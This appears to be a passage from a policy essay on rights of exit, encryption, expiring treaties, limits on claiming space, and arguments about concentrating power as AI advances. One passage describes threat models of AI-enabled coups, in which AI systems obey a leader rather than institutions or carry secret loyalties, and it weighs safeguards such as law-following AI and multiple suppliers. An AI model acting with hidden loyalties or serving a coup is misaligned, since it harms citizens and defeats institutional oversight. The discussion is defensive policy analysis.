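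Such a framework could weaken a bad ruler without an invasion by letting his subjects leave, though he might keep his territory and his beliefs.

Nozick recognized that some communities would keep their members ignorant of the alternatives or stop them from leaving. He also thought that "leave if you don't like it" is a weaker answer than "don't join", since people put down roots. He suggested that new members sign a contract entitling them to compensation if the community later changed its rules, so that they could pay to move. But people born there would have had no chance to negotiate a contract, and a ruler who controls the courts could ignore it.

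A right to leave is also worth little to people if leaving would ruin them. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), which imagines communities that govern themselves through blockchains, discusses whether they could keep the assets of people who leave. Suppose a woman would be $30,000 a year better off elsewhere, and moving would cost her $20,000. She would recover the cost in eight months. If the community also kept her $500,000 in savings, she would need more than 17 years, so she might well stay. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader points out that we can infer that a community is good from people's decision to stay only if leaving is free and nobody is coercing them.

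Nozick wanted a central authority to enforce the right and to stop communities from invading one another. He set aside the question of how to control that authority. In a defense-dominant world, the authority would have to be able to enter an enclave to get anyone out, and an authority with that ability could also conquer the enclave.

Outsiders can still bargain with a ruler to open a border that no army can cross, but only if he wants what they are offering. In 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated emigrants for their education, which could come to several years' pay. It stopped collecting the money the next year, while the US Congress was considering a law to deny trade benefits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Congress passed the law anyway. The Soviet government then rejected its trade deal with the United States, and the number of Jews it let leave fell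 from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, before rising to about 51,000 in 1979.

Digital minds would be even harder to free. A ruler could send one abroad and secretly keep a copy.

The best time to secure a right to leave may be before a government hands its police over to AI. Other countries could refuse to sell it chips unless it trained the AI to let people leave the country and allowed inspectors to test this. A government that intended to keep its people from leaving would probably reject these terms, but it would then have to build its AI police without foreign help.

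### Defenses that work against one's own government

Buterin wants defenses that people can use without relying on a central authority, and encryption is probably the best example. A phone can scramble a message with any of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A government that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need about 11 million years to try them all. This gives one person with a cheap phone an enormous defensive advantage over a state that wants to read the message in transit. But the state can still break into the phone, ban the app, or jail anyone who refuses to unlock their phone.

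Governments benefit from these tools too. The US Naval Research Laboratory did the early work behind Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Spies can hide in it only if many ordinary people use it. Still, cheap encryption probably helps citizens more, because governments already had their own secure lines.

Vaccines protect a dictator's secret police, soldiers and workers as well as dissidents, but few people would withhold vaccines for that reason. The greater danger is that a government that controls the supply can deny it to its opponents, which is one reason to favor vaccines that local laboratories can make. Vaccines also weaken the case for mass surveillance, since an engineered disease would do less harm. Encryption strengthens that case, because it can hide people who are planning to release such a disease.

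Neither protects anyone from soldiers or police. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay in MacAskill's series, discusses three dangers from a study of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. AI systems might obey a leader instead of the country's institutions, they might have secret loyalties, or a small group might have sole access to AI that could plan a coup. MacAskill suggests requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, limiting even senior executives' access to it, and buying military AI from several suppliers.

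If a plotter had a 5 percent chance of corrupting each of four suppliers and needed three of them for a coup, the chance of success would be about one in 2,000, compared with one in 20 with a single supplier. But the chance that at least one supplier was corrupted would rise to 19 percent, and the advantage would largely disappear if all four built on the same AI model.

These safeguards could help a democracy stay democratic, but no dictator would adopt them.

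### Treaties that end

Strong defenses can leave two countries in a war that neither can win, with neither trusting the other to stop fighting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that AI could make their promises more reliable. Each country could let the other verify that its automated army would obey a treaty, for example by refusing to cross a ceasefire line no matter who gave the order. The main weakness is that either side might keep other robots hidden.

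The same technology could make a bad agreement permanent, including a bad constitution for a world government. MacAskill therefore wants major new laws and institutions to end unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. If AI was making history move much faster, the limit could instead be a certain amount of computing done by AI systems. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued, in a letter to James Madison, that every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill notes that Jefferson's argument would not apply to people who never died, although he suspects that over long enough periods they should treat their future selves as different people.

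Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent ones started five years later and took another four. Forethought credits the interim agreements with helping to persuade countries other than the United States to join. They stayed in force until the permanent ones were ready, so slow negotiations did not shut down the network.

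Other agreements expire, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces did in February 2026. Regular renewal puts good rules at risk along with bad ones. If a bad rule has a 30 percent chance of failing each vote, it has an 83 percent chance of disappearing within five votes held over a century. But a good rule with a 5 percent chance of failing each vote still has a 23 percent chance of disappearing in that time. In a note to the essay, Forethought adds that countries might spend huge resources competing for influence before each renewal.

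An expiry date also won't remove a ruler who controls the police. It might if his robots stopped obeying him on that date, much as the AI chips Buterin proposes would stop working without regular approval. But someone would have to make sure he had no other robots, and a foreign enemy would know exactly when to attack.

### Limits on claiming space

Rules about unclaimed resources would apply before anyone had built defenses around them. MacAskill worries that a country or company with a brief lead in technology could seize the Solar System's resources and then outgrow everyone else without a war. Those resources include a billion times as much energy as the Earth gets from the Sun. He thinks a "first come, first served" division is reasonably likely but very unlikely to be the best one.

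His proposals range from outright bans to informal norms. One example from Forethought would bar any country or company from using most of the Sun's output or claiming most of the reachable galaxies this century. Rules could also take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Toby Ord suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would allow travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement.

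Governments could accept such limits now with little sacrifice, because they think large-scale settlement is extremely unlikely within the next few decades. For the same reason, they don't discuss the limits seriously. MacAskill expects governments to become interested perhaps only a few years before settlement begins.

By then one country may have little reason to negotiate. Forethought's podcast reported in November 2026 that SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States might try to use this lead to lock rivals out of space. Rivals would still have some bargaining power, because they could respond by jamming or hacking satellites or by striking launch sites.

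Antarctica is an encouraging precedent. Twelve countries signed a treaty in 1959 that set aside disputes over who owned it, and in 1991 governments agreed to ban mining there. Any of the main treaty members can ask for a review of the ban from 2048. But nobody was making money from Antarctic minerals, which surely made the ban easier to accept.

### A common authority with few duties

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an online essay, argues that the more urgently the world needs a common authority, the fewer duties that authority should have. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a common authority called UniGov, which lets societies live as they like but ensures that people can leave them. For a real example, the essay uses the International Atomic Energy Agency, arguing that if activists used it to promote feminism in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility and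 Iran would get nuclear weapons without becoming more feminist. The essay concedes that powerful countries can ignore the agency, and these are the countries with the strongest defenses.

An authority with few duties may still need enormous power. To stop anyone from engineering a disease, it might have to monitor every laboratory and be able to defeat every army.

Stone's plan for preventing catastrophes in space has this problem. He would stop any civilization from owning enough resources to cause a disaster across the galaxy. Only an enforcer could own more, which would let it defeat anyone who broke the limit. He thinks this could work in practice, at least for catastrophes that take a great deal of energy to cause. But civilizations might combine their resources, so the enforcer would probably have to watch their communications. The enforcer might also become corrupt, change its values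 or cause a catastrophe itself. Stone worries that it would be deeply at odds with free will.

Suppose that if physics allows a catastrophe, one is almost certain within 1,000 years without an enforcer. An enforcer would reduce the risk to 1 percent per century but would have a 5 percent chance per century of becoming a tyrant, or 40 percent over 1,000 years. Someone who considers tyranny as bad as catastrophe should want the enforcer only if the chance that physics allows the catastrophe is above about 43 percent. Stone's estimate of that chance varies between 20 and 70 percent.

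He also considers having many civilizations act together against anyone who exceeds the limit. Strong defenses don't necessarily prevent this. If there were 100 equally strong states and attacking took 60 times the resources of defending, it would take more than 60 states to overpower one. The defensive advantage would work like the large majority that many constitutions require for an amendment. At 200 to 1, even 99 states acting together could not force the other one to comply. But nobody can set the balance so precisely, and some states might leave the fighting to others. A group of 61 could also conquer the remaining 39 one at a time.

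### The argument for concentrated power

Felix Choussat is much more pessimistic about spreading power out. In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, he expects advanced AI to make it possible to build cheap weapons that no defense can reliably stop. Threats of retaliation might restrain two governments, but the more people have such weapons, the more likely one of them will not be deterred. He concludes that someone must control dangerous AI before it spreads. He expects the American and Chinese governments to do this, perhaps by taking over the whole AI supply chain. Other people could still use AI, for example to invent medicines, but only systems that would refuse to help make a biological weapon.

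Choussat accepts that this would put everyone else at the mercy of a few people, but he thinks most might still live very well. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1 percent of it would equal everything the world produces now. Only a few of the rulers would need to be generous, and they could deter the others by threatening to retaliate. He also argues that powerful people at companies such as Google could already ruin many users' lives by revealing what they know, but very rarely do. However, those people have to worry about courts, journalists and competitors, and rulers with a monopoly on advanced AI would have less to fear from them.

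MacAskill gives a different argument for having a single decision-maker, which he finds intriguing but does not trust. Suppose the value of the future depends on five challenges, each with a score between 0 and 1, and that people multiply the scores to get the total. Every score is equally likely. If different people handle each challenge independently, the average total is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If one person handles all five equally well or badly, it is

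∫₀¹ u⁵ du = 1/6,

which is more than five times as high, because one failure no longer spoils four successes. But no score can be negative, so the model leaves out cruel rulers who would make the future worse than nothing. MacAskill also points to the terrible record of centralized power.

A commenter on Choussat's essay replies that many people want to dominate others more than they want to help them. He also argues that the rich will use their wealth to gain power, so people who are comfortable but powerless will not stay comfortable for long. Katzke (2025) warns that controlling a superintelligence would probably give a government more power at home than democratic checks could restrain.

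Katzke also disputes that countries are bound to race for superintelligence. Katzke thinks they face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it was confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by cheating no matter what the other does. If Katzke is right, governments may need reliable evidence about each other's projects more than they need a single authority over them all.

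Choussat's argument is strongest for cheap, fast-spreading weapons with no good defense against them. If even one such weapon exists, relying on widespread defenses could be the worse mistake, because extinction is permanent and people can sometimes recover from tyranny. However, AI-run police might make that recovery impossible.

### Rules first or defenses first?

Nobody can force a country with strong enough defenses to join an agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy research institute, observes that no one can force today's nuclear states to give up their weapons, and that their leaders think disarming unilaterally would destroy them politically.

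The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 suggests that early agreements help. Most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons while they still had none, and nearly all have kept that promise. But North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 without anyone invading it.

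Another reason to act early, according to Choussat, is that the cost of training a given AI system falls quickly. If it fell by two thirds every year, a system that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $1.4 million six years later. Governments that had waited would then have to watch thousands of organizations instead of a handful.

Early rules may be worse than later ones. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that adopting space treaties now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later have helped people write better ones. Expiry dates partly address this problem, as do rules that take effect only after specified events. But a temporary limit is useful only if nobody has become powerful enough to reject its replacement by the time it expires.

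Some defenses, such as air filters and vaccines, don't need a treaty first and should not wait for one. Governments that feel safe may also be more willing to admit inspectors. Agreeing on rules first matters much more for defenses that could prevent anyone from stopping a dangerous project or ruler, such as fortified data centers, AI-run police and armed settlements in space. Governments could build the rules into these defenses, for example by letting inspectors install sensors in a data center during its construction. The owner could remove the sensors later, but other governments would at least know.
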